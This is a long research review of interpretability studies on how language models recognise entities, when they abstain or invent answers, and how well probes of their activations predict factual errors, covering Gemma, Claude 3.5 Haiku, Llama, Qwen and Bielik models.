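Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that track whether a model knows an entity. They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete sentences about each one, such as one about who directed *12 Angry Men*.

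The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded entities with exactly one right answer.

They recorded which features were active at the last token of each name, where the model has read the whole name. Each feature *j* then received a separation score:

*s*(*j*) = share of known entities on which *j* is active − share of unknown entities on which *j* is active

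A feature active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that mark unknown entities, the researchers instead subtracted the known-entity rate from the unknown-entity rate. They wanted features that worked for every kind of entity, so they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and picked the top one. A feature that separated famous films from obscure ones but did nothing for cities would rank low.

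The best features separated the two groups well. In the smaller Gemma, scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. One feature was active on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The altered titles contain only ordinary words, so odd spelling can't explain why the second feature was active on them. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were, as expected, active more often and the "known" features less often.

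The discarded cases are the relevant ones for mid-frequency entities, because a model that gets one attribute right and the rest wrong probably recognises the name but can't recall much about it. Ferrando and colleagues chose features that separate the two extremes, and their results don't show how those features behave for entities in between. Some mid-frequency entities may also be in the "known" group, since two right answers were enough to qualify, however many others were wrong. The researchers accept that some labels are inaccurate, because a model can correctly guess an attribute of an entity it has never encountered.

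### Making Gemma abstain or invent

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. It abstained on some of them without intervention, and on nearly all of them when the researchers turned up the "unknown" feature. Turning up the "known" feature reduced abstention slightly, and preventing the model's weights from writing in the "unknown" direction reduced it a lot.

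In one example, Gemma normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, but invented an answer when the researchers turned up the "known" feature. In another, it declined to answer a question about a famous player when they turned up the "unknown" feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before Google trained it to behave as an assistant. Since the same directions changed how often the chat model declined to answer, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the later training reused a distinction the model had already learned.

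The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. A language model moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. In Gemma, early heads combine information from the words of a name in its last token, and later heads copy attributes from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Two of these later heads, in layers 18 and 20, attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. Turning up the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the entity was famous, and turning up the "known" feature increased it.

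This makes the steering results harder to interpret. When the "unknown" feature is turned up, the model might abstain because the feature marks the name as unfamiliar, or because the stored fact no longer reaches the end of the prompt.

Gemma's answers poorly reflected the difference between known and unknown entities. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it leaned towards "yes", and amplifying the "known" feature strengthened that tendency only slightly.

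### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how such features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They graphed the features that contributed to a particular word in the reply, then altered some of them to test whether the reply changed as they expected from the graph.

Haiku does not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When it continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it generated "pickleball". This is reasonable for a system that predicts text, because a sport almost always comes next. When a user asked the assistant which sport he plays, it generated an apology and a statement that it had no record of him.

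The graph suggests the following steps:

1. Any question in the format of a chat activates a group of "can't answer" features. The assistant therefore starts out inclined to abstain.
2. The parts of the name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The question about sport activates features that favor the names of sports, but in Batkin's case the push to abstain is stronger.
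4. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The researchers then asked Haiku for a paper by Josh Batson and one by Andrej Karpathy, both AI researchers. Batson's name was not familiar enough to activate the "known answer" features, and Haiku abstained. Karpathy's name did activate them. Several of the features that were active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Haiku then named the ImageNet paper, a plausible guess for someone known for work on deep learning. The participants who had heard of Yale but did not know which state it was in made much the same kind of mistake.

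These are the main interventions:

| Question | Normal reply | Change | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Abstains | "Known answer" features turned up | A seemingly random sport, even chess |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | "Known answer" features turned down | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | "Unknown name" features turned up | Still no abstention |
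| A paper by Batson | Abstains | "Known answer" features turned up | An invented answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | False title | "Known answer" features turned down a lot | Eventually abstains |

The result in the third row did not fit the circuit. If unfamiliarity with a name leads the model to abstain, making Jordan's name look unfamiliar should have caused some abstention. The other interventions mostly worked, but only when the changes were large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

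They were also cautious about interpreting the circuit. It could reflect some deeper awareness of what the model knows, or the model could be guessing from the name alone that it will have an answer. The Karpathy case favors the second explanation, because features for knowing the answer were active when the model did not know it. But this is one naturally occurring error in one model, and other errors could have different causes.

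### Changes within the natural range

Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma by adding a direction about twice as large as its activations. A change that large might make a model abstain through mechanisms it never otherwise uses.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the same two features. They first replicated the original findings. On 800 entities not used to choose the features, the "known" feature separated known entities from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.874, and the "unknown" feature did so with 0.745. Steering with the "unknown" feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities.

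They then set the "unknown" feature at the name's last token to a high but natural value, which only about 5% of ordinary inputs exceed. Abstention rose by 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from no change. When they raised the feature at the same token to the level used in the original steering, which is higher than any in natural text, abstention rose by 12 points. The original method also altered every token after the name, which may explain why its effect was much larger.

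Another of their tests swaps values between questions. The researchers paired a question about a known entity with a similar question about an unknown one, then copied the feature's value from the unknown question into the known one. If *D* is the share of questions on which the model abstains, the result is

installation = [*D*(known, with the unknown value) − *D*(known)] / [*D*(unknown) − *D*(known)]

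A result of 1 means that the copied value reproduces the whole natural gap in abstention. Copying in the other direction gives removal, the share of the gap that disappears when an unknown entity gets a known entity's value. Che and Li ran the same test on a broader signal, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities:

| Signal | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
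| "Unknown" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| "Known" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average difference | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average difference | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Copying the "unknown" feature accounts for only about 3 points of Gemma's natural gap of about 28. With 148 question pairs, none of the four single-feature results was distinguishable from zero.

The average difference has a much larger effect, and this is the best evidence that recognition affects abstention at natural strengths. In Llama, giving a known entity the value of an unknown one produced almost the full 45-point gap. Removing the signal from unknown entities hardly reduced the gap, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate. In Gemma, copying the value did not produce most of the gap, but removing the signal eliminated more than half of it.

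Che and Li also compared different names for the same entity. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used an entity's common name, such as the game title *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used an obscure one, such as "BFP4F". Copying all the activations at the name from one version to the other recovered nearly all of the difference, but copying the "known" feature alone recovered none. That feature evidently tracks familiarity without carrying the information that makes the answer more accurate.

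So a recognition signal exists and can influence answers, but probably no single feature contains it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, supports a similar conclusion about the base model. The model's answers barely changed after the removal of 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for invented people.

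The post also reports that boosting 4,697 features active for Jordan but not for Batkin made "basketball" the model's top answer for Batkin's sport. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5% at twice the normal strength, then fell to 1.6% at five times. This is weaker evidence about recognition than it appears, because many of those features presumably represent Jordan himself, including his sport. Anthropic's test avoided this problem by turning up general "known answer" features. The model then named a seemingly random sport, which suggests that these features affected whether it answered rather than which sport it chose.

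### Detecting an unknown entity without abstaining

A clear internal signal that an entity is unfamiliar can have little effect on what the model writes. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 50 questions about invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe told the two apart perfectly, but the model still invented answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

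The researchers then took the average difference in activations between the two groups and added it to the model's activations. This direction also separated invented from real entities perfectly, but adding it made Gemma abstain less. A direction built from words that tend to open a refusal, such as "cannot", worked better for steering but was a poor detector. The directions for detecting and steering were almost at right angles.

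Names like Norlandia are easy to spot as fakes, so a perfect score on 100 questions may partly reflect how the names sound. Galeone and colleagues respond that the activations also separated common from obscure real entities, with an AUROC of 0.993. Their result is hard to reconcile with Che and Li's, since both teams took an average difference in the same model. But the two teams read the activations at different tokens and asked about different entities, and Che and Li copied natural values instead of adding a fixed amount. The recognition signal is probably several overlapping signals, only some of which lead the model to abstain.

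Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model trained to reason, and found the same pattern. The best feature was again in the middle layers and reached an AUROC of 0.814, but ordinary probes did at least as well. Turning that feature up or down did not improve the model's choice of when to abstain. Removing 200 features raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced right answers from 8% to zero. Since the model answered only 8% correctly before the removal, "known" can't have meant that it could reliably answer the questions.

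In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder extracted directions associated with inventing facts about unknown entities and used them to steer a model with little other disruption. Some models probably lack such a direction, since a search in a smaller Qwen model found no single feature for inventing answers.

### Is abstaining the default?

That search is part of *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), which also challenges the first step of the Haiku circuit. Haiku abstains by default and recognition switches abstention off, but Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and something has to switch abstention on.

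Kazei used 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about well-known facts, some about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and the rest about events after the training data ended. One obscure question asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The answer was Rod Steiger, but the model confidently named another actor.

The 153 obscure questions are the closest these studies come to a set of mid-frequency cases. Qwen got about two thirds of them wrong and did not abstain on any. All of its 147 abstentions were on questions about later events, nearly all of which mention a year. Qwen seems to have abstained in response to recent dates rather than to its own lack of knowledge.

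The model's activations did predict whether it would abstain before it generated any text. A probe trained to distinguish abstentions from wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.944, and its accuracy was 7.4 points higher than that of the best classifier using only the question's wording and category. For Gemma 2 2B, the advantage was 16.3 points. The comparison with the question-only classifier matters because a probe could score well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

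When Kazei pushed the activations towards abstention, most wrong answers began like refusals, but only about a third of these became real abstentions. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words worked equally well. Pushing the activations the other way turned most abstentions into false answers but left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens, not the knowledge behind it.

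Differences in training could explain why the default varies. Base models have no reason to abstain by default, and the forum post found no such tendency in base Gemma. Developers add it later, in different ways. According to Kazei, Meta tested which questions Llama 3 got confidently wrong and trained it to decline them, while the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma include no such step. The contrast isn't absolute, since Ferrando and colleagues note that Google trained Gemma 2 on some refusals. But in small tests by Galeone and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about an invented entity, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B declined 40%. The Haiku circuit may therefore have more to do with how one company taught one model to abstain than with how language models work in general.

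### Does the signal grow with training frequency?

If the recognition signal grows gradually with the number of times an entity appears in the model's training data, mid-frequency entities should produce a signal of intermediate strength, which could be used as a warning that an answer is risky. If the signal reaches full strength after a few appearances, mid-frequency entities should produce a signal as strong as famous ones do, and it could not be used this way.

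The available evidence favors a gradual change in the signal as entities become more common, but none of the studies above plots the signal against how often each entity appears in the training text. Haiku's "known answer" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan. Galeone and colleagues separated common real entities from obscure ones. In the Polish Bielik models, a measure of activations separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of at least 0.97, although *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) attributes part of the wider signal to the names' spelling.

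Two studies of OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public, come closer to measuring frequency. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tried to predict how often terms occurred in training, such as "The Beatles" alone or together with "John Lennon". It approximated the model's step from a subject to an answer with a simple linear formula, then based its predictions on measures of that formula. The measures contained information about frequency that the model's output probabilities did not, and a predictor built on one model also worked on another. The activations evidently contain some information about how often a term appeared in training, but the measures concern links between a subject and an answer more than recognition of a name.

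*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often entities' names and aliases appeared in all the text used to train two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It reports that these counts explain the models' judgements of which entities are popular. But the finding is about what the models say, and a model can judge popularity correctly without using the same information to decide whether to abstain.

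The size of the activations may also matter. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* cites earlier work in which entities that were more frequent in training had larger activations. The paper found that activations for the subject were about as large when the model made an error based on a real association as when it answered correctly. They were smaller only for errors unconnected with the subject. Haiku's answer about Karpathy looks like the first kind of error because it draws on a real link between Karpathy and deep learning. A stronger signal might therefore not have prevented it.

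### Catching invented entities as the model writes them

The signals described so far concern a name in the question. A model can also invent names, dates and references during a long answer, and by then its activations reflect what it has just written. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag such inventions token by token.

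They asked models for long answers about medicine, law, famous people and other subjects, with as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the text and marked it as supported or not. They trained the probe to predict these marks from the activations at each token. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because an error often lies in only part of a phrase, such as the last digits of a year.

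On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small changes to the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached only 0.71 despite needing far more computation. The second probe reached 0.98 on short trivia answers and 0.88 on mathematics problems, which contain no named entities to flag.

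These figures are less reassuring in practice. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real entities, the improved probe catches about 72% of invented ones. If 20 of the 100 entities in a long answer were invented, the probe would flag about 14 of them and 8 real ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be wrong.

The labels also contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted false details in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 80.6% of the false details and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

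A probe trained on one model could also find inventions in text written by another, usually with an AUROC only 0.02–0.04 lower. The probe had no access to the second model's activations, so it can't have been detecting that model's uncertainty as it wrote. It may have been detecting whether the text fits what the reading model has learned, which would be closer to a feeling of rightness than to a feeling of knowing. Probes on larger models detected inventions better, as one would expect if knowledge helps, but Obeso and colleagues point out that those probes also had more adjustable weights.

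The method has the most trouble with false links between real entities. Obeso and colleagues designed it to detect made-up entities, and they acknowledge that many errors are false links instead. Haiku's answer about Karpathy is one of these, since the ImageNet paper is real.

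## Does recognising an entity tell a model whether it can recall the fact asked for?

A recognition signal is a good predictor of errors about names a model barely knows, but a poor predictor of whether a particular answer about a name it knows well is right. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy was one example, and larger studies have since found the same pattern in other models.

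Probes of a model's activations can also often distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which recognition of the entity alone can't explain. But this signal is weaker than the one for recognition, carries over less well to new kinds of question, and works badly on errors that come from real associations with a familiar subject.

### Famous athletes with invented titles

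*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Grzegorz Brzezinka, July 2026) measured recognition and recall on the same names in four Polish models from the Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion weights. The names were for athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that sounded Polish. The prompt asked for one sentence saying who the person was or what the place was.

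Brzezinka's main measure needs no training. It uses the activations of the neurons in one layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If neuron *i* has activation *a*ᵢ, its share of the layer's activity is

*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / (*a*₁² + *a*₂² + *a*₃² + …)

and the concentration of the activity is *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + … This would be 1 if a single neuron had all the activity and 0.01 if 100 neurons shared it equally. A second measure, the entropy of the shares, rises as the activity spreads out. The table gives the AUROC for athletes, using whichever measure and layer worked best, next to the number of famous athletes each model described correctly:

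| Model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Fully correct, strict | Fully correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Picking the best of many layers inflates these figures, so 0.5 is too low a baseline. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the whole selection, 95% of the results were below about 0.71. The scores for famous names are far above that level in every model. Obscure and invented names are much harder to tell apart, and in the smallest model the difference could be due to chance. A trained probe separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

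To measure recall, Brzezinka drew five answers about each athlete, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the ones about famous athletes. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed. Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Some answers also failed the strict grading only because a length limit had cut them off. Under the lenient grading, which allowed for this, the number of athletes counted as correct still rose steeply with model size. The smallest model separated famous names from the rest about as well as the largest did, but it could say far less about them without making something up, so even national sports stars were in effect mid-frequency entities for it.

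If the measures of concentration also tracked recall, they should separate the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. They did so only weakly and inconsistently. In comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the better measure reached 0.68–0.78, which is close to what chance selection could produce with so few names. Some of the best results also came from the first layers, where the model has hardly processed the text. A trained probe reached 0.929 in the 11B model, but that comparison included only nine athletes the model got wrong. In the 1.5B model, where the groups were closest in size, the probe reached only 0.584, below the 0.677 it achieved with shuffled labels.

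Brzezinka reports that semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers, was better at detecting wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.78–0.87. That test covered all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. A measure can get a high AUROC on it just by picking out unfamiliar names, so the figures don't show that semantic entropy detects errors about famous athletes.

The Bielik models almost never acted on their recognition signal. They refused only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, though two thirds of those answers concerned obscure or invented people. Both refusals came from the 11B model. The demand for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but on the same prompts Gemma 4 12B refused all five times for 24 of the invented athletes and 28 of the obscure ones. Among the famous athletes, it refused all five times for 7, answered correctly all five times for another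 7, and did neither for the remaining 28. A model can therefore refuse mainly on unfamiliar names and still give unreliable answers about many others.

This is a small study with Brzezinka as its only author. Models from a single company did all the grading, and they graded only the answers about athletes. The rise from 0 to 19 athletes with correct answers is too large to be grading noise. The failure to find a signal for recall is less certain evidence, because a test with 42 athletes could easily miss a modest signal.

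### Errors built on real associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* suggests why such a signal might be hard to find. Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth in 12,293 prompts. Llama answered 3,506 correctly.

The researchers then sorted the errors by how much each answer depended on the person named. They blocked later tokens from attending to the name and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the probabilities changed by more than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if they changed by less. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

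The paper's example of an unassociated error is a model completing "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". The model has learned nothing useful about Brenda Johnston, so it supplies a plausible city. The example of an associated error is the false statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, and the model can use that link to produce true statements as well as false ones. The paper's example of a true statement, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also false. His association with the city is real, since he taught law there, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

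In ordinary recall, information about the subject moves from its name to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to produce an answer. The model can retrieve "Chicago" this way whether it is asked where Obama taught or where he was born. The answer is correct only for the first question, but in both cases it comes from something the model learned about Obama.

Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors depended on this route much as correct answers did. Part of this resemblance follows from their method, since they used the blocking test to define associated errors. Better evidence comes from two further interventions, in which they corrupted the activations at the subject's name and at the end of the prompt. Both had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors, and weaker effects on unassociated errors.

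The activations at the end of the prompt follow a similar pattern. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors. A value of 1 would mean that they all pointed in the same direction. In unassociated errors, little information about the person reaches the end of the prompt, so the activations mostly reflect the wording of the question. These errors therefore resemble one another and are easy to pick out.

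Here is how well different scores separated Llama's correct answers from each kind of error:

| Score | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
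| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Page views contain no information about the model's activations or its answer, yet they did nearly as well as the probes on unassociated errors. Much of a probe's apparent success at detecting errors may therefore come from detecting obscure subjects. On associated errors, page views and answer probability were useless. The best probe scored 0.69, which is too low to rely on but better than chance, so the activations do differ somewhat between these errors and correct answers.

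Training a model to refuse had the same problem. The researchers trained Llama on 1,000 errors of one kind, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers that it was meant to keep, then tested it on new questions. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of the questions that had produced such errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It had learned to refuse unfamiliar subjects, but was no more likely to refuse when it was about to make an associated error than when it was about to be right. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of the questions that had produced errors of that kind.

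The two kinds of error are less distinct than their names suggest. The threshold is an average for correct answers, so many correct answers must also fall below it, and an "unassociated" error can still depend partly on the subject. The results also come from only two fairly small models and four kinds of question.

Associated errors may be most common for mid-frequency entities, although Cheang and colleagues concluded that they mainly affect popular subjects. The researchers based this on a rise from 1% of answers about the least-viewed people to 14% about the most-viewed. Across all of Llama's answers, the rate was 11.4%. If the three popularity bands contained equal numbers of questions, the middle band would need about 29% correct answers, 19% associated errors and 52% unassociated errors to match the totals. Associated errors would be more common in the middle band than in the top one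 if the bottom band held more than about a fifth of the questions; if it held less, they could still be most common in the top band.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also give a wrong answer when it can recall the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, studied such errors in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They first asked each model each general-knowledge question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. They counted the answer as known if the model was right all six times and as unknown if it was never right. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between. The models knew the answers to about two thirds of the trivia questions (TriviaQA) and about a third of the questions that people had typed into Google (Natural Questions).

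The researchers then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts told the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and others resembled ordinary requests for help. One described a weaker student who only had to pass a test. The models now got roughly 4–14% of the known questions wrong. For example, Llama first correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

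Simhi and colleagues tested whether the right answers were still available by moving the activations in a direction that separated correct answers from errors. This corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions, but only 5–7% of errors on unknown ones. The difference supports their division between the two kinds of error, since changing the activations can't supply a fact the model never learned. But most errors on known questions remained. Six right answers to one prompt show only that the model can recall the fact under those conditions, and that recall may be fragile.

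Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The confident errors recurred under different prompts more often than other errors did, so they were not just noise. Among questions that two models both had the knowledge to answer, their errors overlapped little, which suggests that the cause lies more in the model than in the question.

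These results suggest that a model needs more than a better signal of what it can recall. On WikiProfile, even strong models failed to recall many facts they had stored. In *HACK*, the models had stored the fact and recalled it six times, yet a harmless change of wording led to a wrong answer. A signal that correctly indicated that the model could recall the fact would not have prevented these errors.

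### Can activations predict whether an answer is right?

Several studies find that activations do predict whether an answer will be right. The earliest point at which a probe can look for this is the end of the question, before the model has begun to reply. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this with six open models of 7 to 70 billion weights. They averaged the activations for questions a model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference:

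*w* = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

They then scored each new question by how far the model's activations lay along *w*. They trained this probe on TriviaQA and tested it on questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and which country won an Olympic event. The probe ranked questions by difficulty better than the models' own stated confidence did. It also beat classifiers trained on the text of the questions, which suggests it used information about the particular model. Among models that sometimes answered "I don't know" unprompted, these replies were strongly associated with the probe's score. Training on as few as 160 questions gave good results.

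However, this evidence is also consistent with a probe that detects only whether the model recognises the entity, not whether it can recall the fact. In the test sets, the question stays much the same while the city, person or event changes. A probe that detected only whether the model recognised Hungerford could therefore predict fairly well whether it would place the town in the right country. A sharper test would keep the entity fixed and vary the fact, for instance by asking for Marilyn Monroe's profession and then for her father's. The model would recognise her name equally well in both cases, so any difference in the score would have to come from something else.

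Comparing several answers to one question is another way around this problem. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each TriviaQA question 30 times and used a probe to choose among the answers. Since every answer to a question concerns the same entity, a pure recognition signal could not help the probe distinguish between them. The probe nevertheless chose better answers than the model's usual method of generating them. Accuracy rose by 30–40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which the model showed no clear tendency to give the right answer, but very little on questions it already answered correctly most of the time.

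The probe predicted whether a reply would be correct most accurately when it read the activations at the answer itself, such as the token "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For the chat version of Mistral, a probe on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token of the reply. For the chat version of Llama, the figures were 0.77, 0.83 and 0.81. The activations therefore carry some information about whether the model will be right before it answers, and more once it has produced the answer. This parallels the difference between a feeling of knowing and a feeling of rightness, although a probe's score is not evidence that the model feels anything.

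Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the comparison of answers more exact. They asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and drew 1,000 answers to each. They then paired every right answer with every wrong answer to the same question. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to a given score, is

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

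A value of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The researchers calculated *K* for a probe on the activations and for several scores based on the model's output probabilities, including the probability of replying "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. The probe's *K* was higher in all three models, by 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

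In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer to the list to see how the probe would rank it. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it, much as a person who can't recall a name may still pick it out of a list. If many of the wrong answers are unlikely or invented names and the right one is a real author, some of these successes may simply reflect the model recognising the author. The model would then have some information about the answer without knowing that this author wrote the book.

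These studies show that activations contain information beyond whether the model recognises the entity in the question, but not that this information helps detect the errors that recognition misses. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to identify different patterns of error. The probes were good at identifying questions to which a model gave more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84–0.90), but poor at identifying those to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59–0.67). Associated errors probably belong mostly to the second group, since a strong link such as the one between Obama and Chicago will tend to produce the same answer each time.

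### Probes on new kinds of question

A probe is of limited use if it works only on questions like those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most beat chance, but they rarely did better than a simple score based on the model's output probabilities. The probes transferred best between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe worked on questions about cities and people but failed on mathematics problems. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that all the detectors it analysed were close to random on data unlike their training data.

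One reason for poor transfer is that probes can learn shortcuts. If wrong answers in the training set tend to be longer, a probe may learn to detect length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to judge whether the word fitted. Both words followed right and wrong answers equally often, so the length of an answer could not reveal the correct label. They trained the probes on TriviaQA, using three models of about 2 to 3 billion weights, and tested them on two other datasets:

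| Test questions | New method, AUROC | Ordinary probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same dataset) | 0.69–0.76 | 0.62–0.77 |
| HaluEval | 0.68–0.74 | 0.61–0.69 |
| PopQA | 0.57–0.68 | 0.54–0.64 |

The new method transferred better in five of six comparisons. But both kinds of probe did worst on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure entities and so comes closest of the three to testing mid-frequency ones. Grading may explain part of this, because models often responded to PopQA questions by asking which person or work the user meant, and the researchers counted those replies as wrong. The information also seems to be spread more widely across the activations for these questions. When Bhandari and colleagues compressed Gemma's activations from 2,304 numbers to 16, the probe kept 72% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA but lost all of it on PopQA.

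Recognition transfers much better. In Brzezinka's study, a probe trained to separate famous from invented names in one category, such as athletes, had an average AUROC of 0.92–0.99 on the other three. The largest failures involved cities, whose prompt was worded differently. Transfer from writers to cities became almost perfect when both used the same wording, although probes trained on cities still did worse on writers.

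The optimistic and pessimistic studies are compatible because they contain different mixes of errors. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, about 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, so a probe that mostly detects unfamiliar subjects will seem to detect false answers well on an ordinary set of questions. On an equal mix of correct answers and both kinds of error, their probes reached an AUROC of about 0.8, close to the 0.83–0.85 that Orgad and colleagues found on trivia. This average obscures how much worse a probe does when the model knows the subject well enough to retrieve a real but irrelevant association.

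## How well do models judge what they know?

Reading a model's activations requires access to its weights, which the developers of the strongest models do not give to outsiders. Anyone can use simpler methods, such as asking a model whether it knows an answer, asking how confident it is in an answer it has given, or repeating a question several times to see whether the answers agree.

These methods usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but not well enough to rely on. Some of their success probably comes from detecting questions that are hard for any model, and they can go wrong when a question brings up plausible associations. Training a model on new facts can also make it worse at judging what it knows. Current models know far more than those of 2025, but on one leading benchmark the most knowledgeable model still gives a false answer to more than half of the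 questions it doesn't get right.

### Three measures

A model's yes-or-no judgement before answering is the nearest equivalent of a feeling of knowing. Researchers ask the model something like "Can you answer this question correctly?" and record its reply, or the probability it gives to "yes". Stated confidence is closer to a feeling of rightness, because the model gives it after answering, for example by naming an author and then adding that it is 90% sure.

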